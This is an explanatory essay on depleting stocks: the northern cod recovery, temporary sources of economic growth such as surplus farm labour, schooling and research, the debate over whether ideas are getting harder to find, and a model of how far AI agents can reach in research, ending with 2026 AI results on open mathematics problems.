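Overfishing probably caused most of the decline before the moratorium, and natural deaths then deepened and prolonged it. The weak recovery after 1992 is hard to attribute to fishing, because the spawning stock barely grew between 2016 and 2024 even though fishing mortality has stayed below 0.05 since 2004. Fishing methods had also changed, as inshore crews adopted echo sounders and better navigation. Northern cod therefore shows clearly how a catch rate can mislead, but it only partly fits the pattern of an unchanged process using up its stock.

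### The reopened fishery

The government lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the spawning stock grew from 338,000 tonnes that year to 542,000 at the start of 2026, with a 70% chance that it is in the department's "healthy zone". In June the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) gives the total harvest rate as 12%. A scientist interviewed by Forward puts it at 5 to 7%, but the two figures probably describe different years, since the reported catch in 2025 was about 6% of the spawning stock and the new quota is about 11%.

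Part of the improvement in the stock's status comes from a new definition of "healthy". The conservation group Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) that a few years ago the department would have classed the same amount of fish as critically depleted. The department acknowledges that lower benchmarks have improved the stock's status more than the change in biomass justifies. But if the department's estimate of 60% growth in two years is even roughly right, Oceana goes too far in denying any meaningful increase in the number of cod.

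That estimate still depends on reconciling inconsistent measures. Fishermen have been returning fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected from the larger catches, and nobody knows why. The department has left out tagging data from 2020 onwards because they conflict with the survey and catch records. Its projections include yearly catches of about 43,000 tonnes, which is below the new quota, and 64,000 tonnes, which is above it. The projected chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026 is 36% at the lower catch and 44% at the higher one.

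## Economic growth from schooling, farm workers and more researchers

Income per person can grow steadily for decades because of changes that cannot go on forever. A country gets richer when a larger share of its people take jobs, stay in school longer, leave farms for more productive work, or do research. Each of these changes has a limit. For example, a country cannot employ more than 100% of its people. The stock here is everyone who has not yet made the change, such as farm workers who could still move to a factory.

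When there are no more farm workers to move to factories, income stops growing but stays at the level it has reached, because the people who already moved keep working there. This differs from oil or cod, where output falls when the stock runs out.

### A country that grows by 2% a year, then by 0.3%

Suppose 45% of the people in a country have jobs. The employed share grows by 1% a year, to 45.45% in the first year, and stops at 60% after 29 years. Average schooling rises from 8 to 12 years over 40 years, and each extra year makes a worker 7% more productive. New ideas add another 0.3% a year indefinitely.

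| Years | From employment | From schooling | From ideas | Growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–29 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| 30–40 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 41 onwards | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

As with a constant draw, growth stays level for 29 years and then suddenly halves. The eventual drop from 2% to 0.3% lengthens the time income takes to double from 35 years to about 230.

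### Surplus farm labour and the Lewis turning point

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), the economist W. Arthur Lewis described how a poor country can grow by drawing on workers it hardly needs in their current jobs. He explained that some family farms have so many workers that if a few left, the others could produce just as much by working harder. He saw similar surpluses among dock workers, street traders and servants. A factory owner who pays slightly more than people earn on the farm can hire from this pool without raising wages. Profits grow, and owners reinvest them in new factories, which hire more people.

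Moving workers from farms to factories can raise output a lot. If a factory worker produces four times as much as a farm worker, cutting the share of workers on farms from 80% to 20% more than doubles output per worker. The country cannot repeat a gain of this size because only 20% of its workers are still on farms.

Population growth refills the pool of surplus labour, but usually too slowly. In Lewis's example, a country has to invest 3% of its income to employ 1% more people, so investing 12% creates enough jobs for a workforce growing by 4% a year. Few populations grew faster than 2.5% a year. Eventually the surplus runs out and employers have to raise wages to compete for workers, a change economists now call the Lewis turning point. Employers can delay it by bringing in immigrants or by investing in countries that still have surplus labour, so the relevant stock becomes the world's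 surplus labour rather than one country's.

Lewis also gave four reasons why wages might rise while surplus workers remain. Those still on the farms have fewer people to share the food with, so factories must offer more to attract them. Food may become more expensive as the towns grow. Farmers may earn more on the farm by adopting better seeds and methods. And factory workers may come to expect a higher standard of living.

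These complications made it hard to date China's turning point. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2011), in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point*, used wage surveys because they considered Chinese employment statistics unreliable. Real wages had been rising since 2003, and at an accelerating rate even in slack seasons, so they concluded that the era of surplus labour was over. *Chronicle of a Decline Foretold* (2013), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper by Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye, put the turning point between 2020 and 2025. In an article that June, Das and N'Diaye (2013) pointed out that wages had grown by about 15% a year but lagged behind productivity, so profits were rising, as Lewis's model predicts for a country with surplus labour. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported a third view, that surplus labour was still plentiful.

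Four years after the IMF paper, the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *China's Wage Growth* suggested that the turning point might come early, because manufacturing wages were approaching those of Greece and Portugal. But rising wages alone cannot establish whether the turning point has come, for the reasons Lewis gave. Evidence from the slack season is stronger, because idle farm workers should be easiest to hire then. Everyone in this debate agreed that the stock of surplus workers was finite, but their dates for its exhaustion differed by almost two decades.

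### Soviet and East Asian growth

In the 1950s the Soviet economy was growing so fast that the economist Calvin Hoover thought it might overtake the American one by the early 1970s. In *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994), the economist Paul Krugman describes how others reached a different conclusion through growth accounting. This method measures how much of a country's growth comes from larger inputs, such as more workers, better-educated workers and more machines and buildings. The rest is growth in efficiency, or output per unit of input.

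Soviet planners had moved millions of workers from farms to cities, brought millions of women into paid work, expanded education and put a growing share of output into new factories. These inputs explained nearly all the growth. The economists who did the accounting therefore expected growth to slow, and it did. They did not foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union, which they could hardly have predicted from inputs alone.

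Krugman argued that East Asia's fast-growing economies were repeating the pattern. His most extreme case was Singapore, where output grew by 8.5% a year between 1966 and 1990 and income per person by 6.6%. The employed share of the population rose from 27% to 51%, which added about 2.7 percentage points a year to the growth of income per person, assuming it did not affect the growth of output per worker. Investment rose from 11% of output to more than 40%. In 1966 more than half of workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school. Krugman concluded that Singapore could not keep up its past growth, since a country that employs 51% of its people cannot double that share again.

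Investment has a further limit, because each additional machine tends to add less than the one before. In Krugman's example, each worker has $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000 a year. The country invests 20% of its output, and new equipment earns a 40% return. The first year's $2,000 of investment adds $800 to output, which is 8% growth. By the time each worker has $20,000 of equipment, output is $14,000 and the return, which corresponds to the grade of ore in a mine, has fallen to perhaps 30%. Investing the same 20% of output now adds $840, which is 6% growth.

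His forecasts had mixed results:

- **Singapore** did slow down, to roughly 6% a year between 1994 and 2010. It still became one of the richest countries in the world. Toh Mun Heng cites IMF figures that rank it third for income per person in 2011, after adjusting for local prices.
- **Japan** did even worse than Krugman's caution implied. On its 1973–92 trend, its income per person would have passed the American level in 2002, but he thought this might never happen. According to Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, Japan's income per person peaked at 86% of the US level in 1995 and then fell to 75%. They find this hard to explain with standard growth theory, so it is weak evidence that Japan had run out of inputs.
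- **China** grew much faster than he expected. Krugman considered 7% a year more realistic than 10%, but growth averaged about 10% between 1994 and 2010.

Krugman's forecast for China is the most instructive failure. He had two estimates of how fast Chinese efficiency was growing, one measured from 1964 and the other from 1978, and suggested a rate halfway between them. He did not estimate how many workers could still leave the farms.

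*Notes on Krugman's Article on Myth of Asian Miracle* (1998) rejects as an illusion some people's belief that the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 proved Krugman right, and with good reason. Diminishing returns to investment should slow growth over many years, and a financial panic can strike an economy whether or not it has untapped workers left.

### Where postwar US growth came from

The United States looks like the opposite of Singapore, because it has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argued that most of the growth since 1950 was temporary, although many economists had taken the steady rate as a sign that the country had settled into its permanent growth rate. He had circulated an earlier version as "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth".

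In his accounting, efficiency also grows when researchers find new ideas, and any number of people can use an idea at once. Unlike a new tractor, which helps one farmer, a better way of growing wheat can help every farmer. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, which in the long run depends on the number of researchers. Because ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers.

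A later version, by Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, divides growth in income per person as follows:

**growth = h + e + m + γ(s + n)**

Here h is the yearly growth in skill per worker, e is growth in the employed share of the population, and m is the gain from putting people and resources to better use. Growth in the number of researchers has two parts, growth in the share of workers who do research (s) and growth in the workforce (n). The factor γ is the percentage by which productivity rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. Jones leaves out capital because it has grown at about the same rate as output.

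With γ at one third, the figures for the United States since the 1950s are

0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 + (2 + 1)/3 = 2.0% a year

Schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the twentieth century, and each extra year made workers 5 to 7% more productive, which gives the 0.5. The 0.2 comes mainly from women taking jobs. The 0.3 is a rough allowance based on a study of how falling discrimination against women and Black Americans let more people do work that suited them. Workers who leave farms for more productive jobs would belong in the same term, but Jones does not estimate their contribution.

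The table compares the three accountings, in percentage points a year. The first two measure growth in output per hour, and the third measures growth in income per person.

| Source of growth | 1950–1993 | 1950–2007 | Since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling and skills | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Employed share | – | – | 0.2 |
| Better use of people and resources | – | – | 0.3 |
| Rising share of workers in research | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
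| Growing workforce | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total, including small items | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Only the growing workforce can keep contributing indefinitely. The other sources supplied about 80% of growth or more in all three versions, and once they stop, the long-run growth rate is only 0.3 or 0.4% a year. Even that rate assumes a growing population, and if the population shrinks permanently, income per person in the model levels off.

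The schooling figures are the most solid part of this argument. About 85% of young Americans finish high school and a third finish a four-year college, and both shares have barely changed since the 1990s. Fernald and Jones show that schooling by year of birth levels off for people born after 1950. The average for all workers can keep rising for decades after that, as older, less educated people retire, so the birth-year figures show the slowdown earlier.

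The research figures are weaker, although they account for the largest part of the temporary growth. In the 2021 version, Jones assumed values for γ and workforce growth and attributed the remaining growth to the research share, so the 2% growth in that share was not measured. The 2002 version used counts of scientists and engineers, whose number grew by 4.8% a year across five rich countries. Jones also tested a case where a quarter of growth came from something outside the model, and schooling and research still explained at least 60%.

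The share of workers who are researchers is also very far from its limit. Less than 1% of workers in those five countries were researchers in 1993. Starting from 1%, the share could keep growing at its postwar rate of 3.6% a year for about 65 years before it reached 10%. Growth in the number of researchers could slow much sooner for other reasons, and it has slowed in rich countries. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the number grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018.

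If the research share leveled off, productivity growth would slow gradually. Jones calculated in 2002 that, on middle assumptions, it would take about 26 years to fall by half. Other plausible assumptions gave estimates from 3 to 82 years.

### Why growth might continue anyway

One reply is that the sources of US growth have changed before without a slowdown. In the nineteenth century, much of the growth came from investing a rising share of output in machines and buildings. That share stopped rising, but schooling and research took over as sources of growth. Income per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23% a year from 1929 to 2007, although Fernald and Jones attribute part of the difference to better measurement. Predicting 2% a year would have worked well throughout. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) describes the growth rate as surprisingly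 stable but argues that many of its sources are temporary.

This is a good reason to distrust any precise date for a slowdown, but a weaker reason to expect 2% growth for another century, because it rests on a single case of one set of growth sources replacing another. Growth has also been slower since about 2003.

Another reply is that much of the world's research talent is still untapped. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. In 1978 China produced almost no PhDs in science and engineering, but by 2010 it was producing 25% more than the United States. Jones estimates that if the number of researchers eventually rises three- to sevenfold, and half the benefit arrives within a century, annual growth will be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points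 higher. Women made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016, and removing the barriers they face could raise growth by up to 0.3 points.

These are large amounts, but adding even the highest of them to a long-run rate of 0.3% gives only about 1% a year. The untapped talent is also finite, so using it would only postpone the slowdown and make it milder.

The most far-reaching possibility is that artificial intelligence (AI) replaces the limited supply of human researchers. Jones models this by letting machines take over a share α of research tasks. The stock of ideas then grows in the long run at

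**n/(β − α)**

where n is workforce growth and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy as a whole. With n at 1%, automating all research would raise the long-run rate only from 0.33% to 0.5%, because people would still produce the goods needed to build the machines.

If machines also replace people in producing goods, growth in the model instead accelerates without limit, because machines can build more machines and find better ideas for making them. Jones called this scenario far-fetched in 2021, before the most recent advances in AI. He also pointed out that computers and laboratory equipment had been automating parts of research for a century without speeding up growth, though growth might have slowed without them.

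Even an unlimited number of artificial researchers could make progress only while there was something left to discover. Jones notes that if there is a best possible technology, machines would reach it in a finite time, and after that the economy could grow only by adding more machines.

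## Research ideas: do the easy ones run out?

Jones expects slow long-run growth because he assumes that ideas get harder to find as people find more of them. He treats undiscovered ideas as a stock in which researchers use up the easy ones first, so each later idea takes more work.

### Innovation as mining

The writer Holden Karnofsky calls this view "innovation as mining". On this view, an innovator only speeds things up, because someone else would eventually have found something similar. A copy of Beethoven born today would therefore be much less impressive than the original. In *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, Karnofsky contrasts this with the common belief that innovators conjure ideas out of nothing.

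Karnofsky's evidence in *Where's Today's Beethoven?* includes counts of critically acclaimed people and works. The number of acclaimed artists and scientists rose between 1400 and 1950, and the number per person shows no clear decline. A decline appears only when he divides by the "effective population", his own estimate of how many people had the education and health to have a realistic chance of acclaim. Because the number per person was roughly level, almost any adjustment for better schooling would produce a decline.

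Critics may also overrate old works or be unable to keep up with new ones. Karnofsky, in *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, gave these explanations more weight and accepted that the stagnation in art might be an illusion. He did not change his mind about science and technology, where economists can measure output without relying on critics.

### The idea production equation

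Economists express the claim as

**growth rate of A = cR^λ A^(−β)**

where A is the stock of ideas already found, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that the same effort produces is divided by 2^β.

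If β is 0, a constant number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990. If β is positive, growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, so research effort must grow β/λ times as fast as ideas do. With λ at 1 and β at 3, Jones's estimate for the US economy, 1% growth a year requires 3% more research every year, or 19 times as much after a century.

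Suppose A is growing by 2% a year when research effort stops rising. The table shows how many years each further doubling of A takes.

| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 117 | 933 | 7,467 |

When β is 1, constant effort adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. When β is 3, even the yearly amount shrinks.

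Ideas never run out in this equation, because A has no ceiling, but each further gain takes more research effort. Someone who accepts the equation should therefore expect progress to keep getting harder, but has no reason to predict a date when it stops.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested the claim on products, industries and firms. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some useful output, such as crop yield, divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage. An industry that spends $80 million when scientists earn $80,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

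Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes their conclusion, summarises the figures. Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year, but the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. Yields of major US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop.

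In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials or scientific articles, and found that each additional year of life came to require more research. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. That implies research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Among private firms, it fell by 8 to 10% a year.

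Clancy, in an OECD essay also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds that researchers largely agree on these patterns but disagree about what they mean. In a simplified example, US corn yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre a year between 1980 and 2008 while agricultural research stayed roughly constant. Annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% only because yields were already higher. Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling research productivity, although a mine that produced the same tonnage each year with the same workforce would not usually be described as running out.

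For chips, research productivity rises or falls depending on whether output is measured in transistors added or in percentage growth. If density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors added to a chip each year rose about three-million-fold. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher was adding over 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. The percentage growth rate stayed the same, so growth per researcher fell by 94%.

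For crops, the decline shows up on both measures. When yields grow by 1.5% a year for 40 years, the yearly gain in bushels becomes about 1.8 times as large. Research grew at least sixfold, so the gain per researcher fell by at least 70%. The whole economy also shows a decline on both measures. Even if productivity had grown by 2% a year for 80 years, its yearly gains would be only about five times as large, with 20 times as much research.

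Percentage growth is a poor guide to whether a stock is running out, but it is still the right measure for forecasting incomes, because living standards double only when output per person doubles.

### Shrinking gains in matrix multiplication

The record of progress on matrix multiplication avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't depend on prices, customers or critics. Matrix multiplication is a basic way of combining two square grids of numbers. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 8, or 2^3. Mathematicians call the 3 the exponent and have looked for methods that lower it. It cannot go below 2, because any method has to handle every number in the grids.

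| Year | Best known exponent | Work multiplied by, when width doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 8 |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 7 |
| 1981 | 2.496 | 5.64 |
| 1990 | 2.3755 | 5.19 |
| 2014 | 2.3729 | 5.18 |
| 2024 | 2.3713 | 5.17 |

Volker Strassen's 1969 discovery alone lowered the exponent by more than 40 times as much as all the work between 1990 and 2024.

The falling gains may mean only that one technique is running out. The records from 1990 to 2014 all came from increasingly elaborate versions of a construction by Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that this approach could not lower the exponent below 2.3725 in the form mathematicians were then using, and that a wide class of variants could not lower it below 2.3078. A different technique might still bring large gains, but nobody knows whether one exists or whether an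 exponent of 2 is possible. Nobody has counted the hours spent on the problem, so the record can't be used to measure gains per researcher.

### Three explanations for the same curve

Output per researcher can fall because few easy ideas are left. It can also fall because researchers have to learn more before they can reach the ideas that remain, or because the institutions that pay them may have got worse at choosing people and projects. Any of these would produce the curves that Bloom and colleagues found, but their other effects would differ.

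| Where to look | Fewer easy ideas | Longer climb to the frontier | Worse institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first discovery | Need not change | Rises | Need not change |
| Yearly output of fully trained specialists | Falls | Holds up | Falls |
| Brand-new fields | High output | High output | Low output there too |
| Countries with different institutions | Similar declines | Similar declines | Different declines |

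In 2009 Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth accounting) found that as knowledge grows, inventors make their first invention later and work in larger teams. This is direct evidence that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. But later starts alone cannot explain much. A researcher who begins original work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career, far less than the 94% fall in research productivity for chips. Specialisation could reduce productivity more, because a problem that one person once understood may now need a team of six.

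Some evidence suggests that institutions are not the main cause. Clancy reports that firms in China and Germany also need more and more research for the same percentage growth, which is hard to blame on American universities or companies. Karnofsky argues that if past cultures had simply been better at supporting innovators, output per person would have risen and fallen as cultures changed, but his charts mostly show a steady decline after an early peak.

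But some institutional changes are international. Clancy's possible causes include the growing use of citations to judge scientists, an ageing scientific workforce and companies' retreat from basic research. Ageing fits more than one column of the table, because longer training also makes scientists older. The cleanest test of institutions' role would be to fund randomly chosen groups of researchers under different rules and compare what they discover.

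Scientists may also lack equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) studied US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and found that output per unit of research labour rose by about 1% a year. They conclude that the scarce input is research capital, and that researchers cannot easily substitute for it. A shortage of laboratories would slow discovery no matter how many easy ideas remained, and more investment could end the shortage.

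### Does discovery refill the stock?

A discovery can raise questions that nobody could have asked before, much as miners expose new rock when they dig. If they double the radius of a spherical cave, they have four times as much wall to work on. Newton could not have worked on gene sequencing, however much easy science was left in his day, because it depended on later discoveries.

The idea production equation already allows for this. Past discoveries use up easy ideas but also supply tools and questions for later ones, and β measures the net effect. In Romer's model β is 0, which means new ideas become available fast enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain exponential growth. A positive β means they don't, but β alone isn't enough to tell whether few new problems are appearing or researchers are using up the old ones quickly.

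*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a short essay on a progress-studies forum, argues that ideas get harder to find but people also get better at finding them. Progress accelerated over most of history, so the second effect has usually been stronger. This is a good argument against treating stagnation as inevitable, but part of the acceleration came from growth in the number of researchers, and that growth has limits.

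Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, whose argument Clancy reviews, think that progress comes mainly from entirely new technologies. After the car was invented, nobody needed to breed faster horses, so rising effort on any one technology is weak evidence that research in general is getting harder. Bloom and colleagues can answer with two broader measures, years of life saved and firms' sales. These would reflect a switch from antibiotics to gene therapy, or from an old product to a new one, and on both measures the same growth still took more research. The medical evidence is the stronger answer, because sales depend on much besides research.

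The scientist Michael Nielsen made a similar objection to Karnofsky. Alan Turing was working in an obscure branch of logic when he opened up computer science, a new field full of easy discoveries. Karnofsky replied that such fields have become rare too. Going by Wikipedia's list of academic fields, six major sciences had taken their modern form by about 1700, and only three or four have appeared since 1800. This count probably understates refill, because it includes newer fields such as genetics and molecular biology under biology, although neither existed in 1700.

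Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in the same year, even though research can take many years to raise productivity. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and their work takes 20 years to have an effect, today's growth comes from a workforce less than half the size of today's. Dividing by today's workforce makes research look less productive than it was, but by the same factor every year, so a fixed delay can't explain a steady decline in research productivity.

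Another part of their argument could, because it treats knowledge as depreciating. If knowledge does depreciate, a larger stock needs more research just to maintain it, and less of the effort goes into new gains.

### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from the growth that follows, so anything that keeps a good idea out of use will look like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk gives the example of a better seed that farmers do not buy because they have never heard of it or because switching is risky. Yields would stagnate even though plant breeders had developed a better seed.

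Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues therefore study the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025). They matched US patents to records of almost all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021. Over this period, real research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same puzzle Bloom and colleagues had found.

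The first step shows no general decline. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded firms, on which many earlier studies relied, but those firms account for a shrinking share of patents. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% obtained about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. These figures are correlations, but each compares a firm with itself over time.

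Firms might be patenting more trivial inventions. To check, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to Asterisk, the 2025 version of their paper found that firms produced three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. The breakthrough data end in 2011, so the check doesn't cover recent years.

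The second step has not weakened either. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The decline after the early 1990s was in the growth that remained after accounting for patents and for the size and age of firms.

These results seriously challenge the simplest version of the mining view, in which each research dollar buys fewer discoveries, but they don't refute the idea production equation. If A is the number of patents, a constant number of new patents per researcher means a β of about 1, which Bloom and colleagues would still call falling research productivity. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents a year doesn't necessarily mean the total grows faster, though they find that the national total did grow faster over the period.

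Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from other firms' discoveries, which may also explain some of the unexplained fall in growth. This could be because dominant companies shut out competitors or because new ideas have fewer uses outside the firm that finds them, and patent counts cannot distinguish between these causes.

Asterisk blames markets, which it says reward innovation less than they used to. It cites research showing that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It also reports that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen even as breakthroughs per dollar have risen. Asterisk admits that nobody has a clear explanation for why the rewards have shrunk.

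Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) estimate in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that the return on an extra dollar of research in US manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s. They also argue that rivals' innovations now make a firm's products obsolete sooner. VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979 and soon lost its lead to Lotus. A firm can make a large profit by displacing a slightly worse product, but the economy gains only the difference between the two. Research can therefore earn firms high returns even when the economy grows slowly.

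Ando and colleagues also ask why companies would keep expanding research if its productivity were falling by 8 to 10% a year. The expansion is weaker evidence against such a decline than it seems, because a 1% improvement is worth ten times as much to a firm with ten times the sales. A company in a growing market can therefore rationally pay more for each improvement.

The explanations call for different policies. If ideas are getting harder to find, more researchers, human or artificial, can keep progress going at a rising cost. If good ideas are failing to spread, adding researchers will not remove the main constraint, as Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues.

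Markets probably explain part of the economy-wide slowdown, since many things besides research affect productivity. But they cannot explain the matrix multiplication record, because a better method lowers the exponent as soon as someone proves it works, whether or not anyone uses it.

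## Open mathematics problems: what AI can reach and what is left

In October 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication from 2.3713 to 2.25, a drop 29 times as large as the total reduction people achieved between 1990 and 2024. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the model's approach is completely different from the one behind the earlier records. Gains shrank over those 34 years because one technique was running out, while a much better method remained to be found.

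How empty a stock looks therefore depends on the searcher's reach, meaning the hardest item that searcher can obtain. Open mathematics problems are good for studying reach because mathematicians keep lists of them and a computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, such as Lean.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents, which work through a task on their own, to robots picking apples beside people. The robots are cheap to run but can reach only the lower branches. The equation is

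**apples remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)**

Here λ is the share of apples within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only humans can pick. Each searcher finds a fixed percentage of the apples left within reach.

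Suppose agents can reach half the apples (λ = 0.5) and search ten times as fast as people for the same money (r_A = 10, r_H = 1). With the first 0.22 units of spending, agents pick about 0.44 of all the apples. With the next 0.22 units, they pick only about 0.05, because few of the apples they can reach are left. People working alone would pick only 0.20 with their first 0.22 units, but they would catch up with agents given the same spending at about 0.69 units, because agents can never pick more than half the apples.

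A sensible planner pays for agents until an extra dollar spent on people would find just as much. That happens when spending on agents reaches

(1/r_A) ln(λ(r_A − r_H)/((1 − λ)r_H))

With the numbers above, this is 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22 units. All further money should go to people.

Running an agent twice therefore does not give twice the result. Cunningham and Shetty thought that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a skilled person could in about a week (elsewhere they say a month), but that a second run would add much less.

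A new model with a longer reach restarts the process. In the next table, agents with a reach of 0.5 work for three rounds, then agents with a reach of 0.7 take over. Each round uses 0.22 units.

| Round | Agents' reach | Share of all apples picked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The model therefore predicts a jump with each generation of AI, followed by a period in which people again do most of the useful searching. Most other models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see in practice because companies release new AI models quickly, people's discoveries open up new problems for agents, and people use AI to speed up their own work.

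### When picking apples makes the agents taller

In a second version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, so each generation of agents helps to build a taller one. Every generation picks all the apples it can reach. The reach of the next generation is then

β(a − ā)

where a is the number of apples picked so far, ā is the number needed before agents become useful at all, and β is the extra reach that each further apple brings. (This β is unrelated to the one in the idea production equation.) Without further human help, progress sustains itself only if

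**f(λ)β > 1**

where f(λ) is how densely the apples hang at the height the agents have reached. Suppose one generation reaches 0.02 higher than the last. If f(λ)β is 1.5, the next two generations gain 0.03 and 0.045, and the gains keep growing as long as the apples stay that dense. If it is 0.5, they gain 0.01 and 0.005, and all the gains together never exceed 0.04.

The condition is stricter if people have already picked some of the apples above the agents' reach. If they have picked a share h of those apples, the same equations give the condition f(λ)β(1 − h) > 1. For example, an f(λ)β of 1.5 is no longer enough once h reaches one third.

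Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate how dense the apples are. Open mathematics problems cannot be used to estimate that density, because solving one usually does little to improve the next AI model. They can be used to test the first version, in which reach rises for reasons other than the problems solved.

### From easy Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

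Thomas Bloom's website collects 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Some are central to whole fields, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that many others had attracted little attention and proved easy once somebody tried them. Some of the first open problems that AI solved came from this list.

Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described the early AI solutions as low-hanging fruit. Tao counted about fifty problems solved with AI assistance and roughly 600 still to go. He compared AI tools to machines set loose in a mountain range, able to jump two metres, higher than any person. They had cleared the lowest walls, and the next big advance in models might let them clear a few more. The mathematician Daniel Litt said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that models had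 not really solved problems that needed creativity.

Later models went much further than "a few more". In April 2026 Bloom named the ten Erdős problems he considered most important. One was the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems whose main result had not improved for at least a decade.

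On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. The evening before, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released a result on the related Euler equations. In *Mathematics is a subject for the young*, Buckmaster (2026) recalls writing that night that mathematics had reached its "Deep Blue–Kasparov" moment, a reference to the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

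OpenAI then published 372 results on 6 October. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. A proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, followed on 20 November. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models proved it in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

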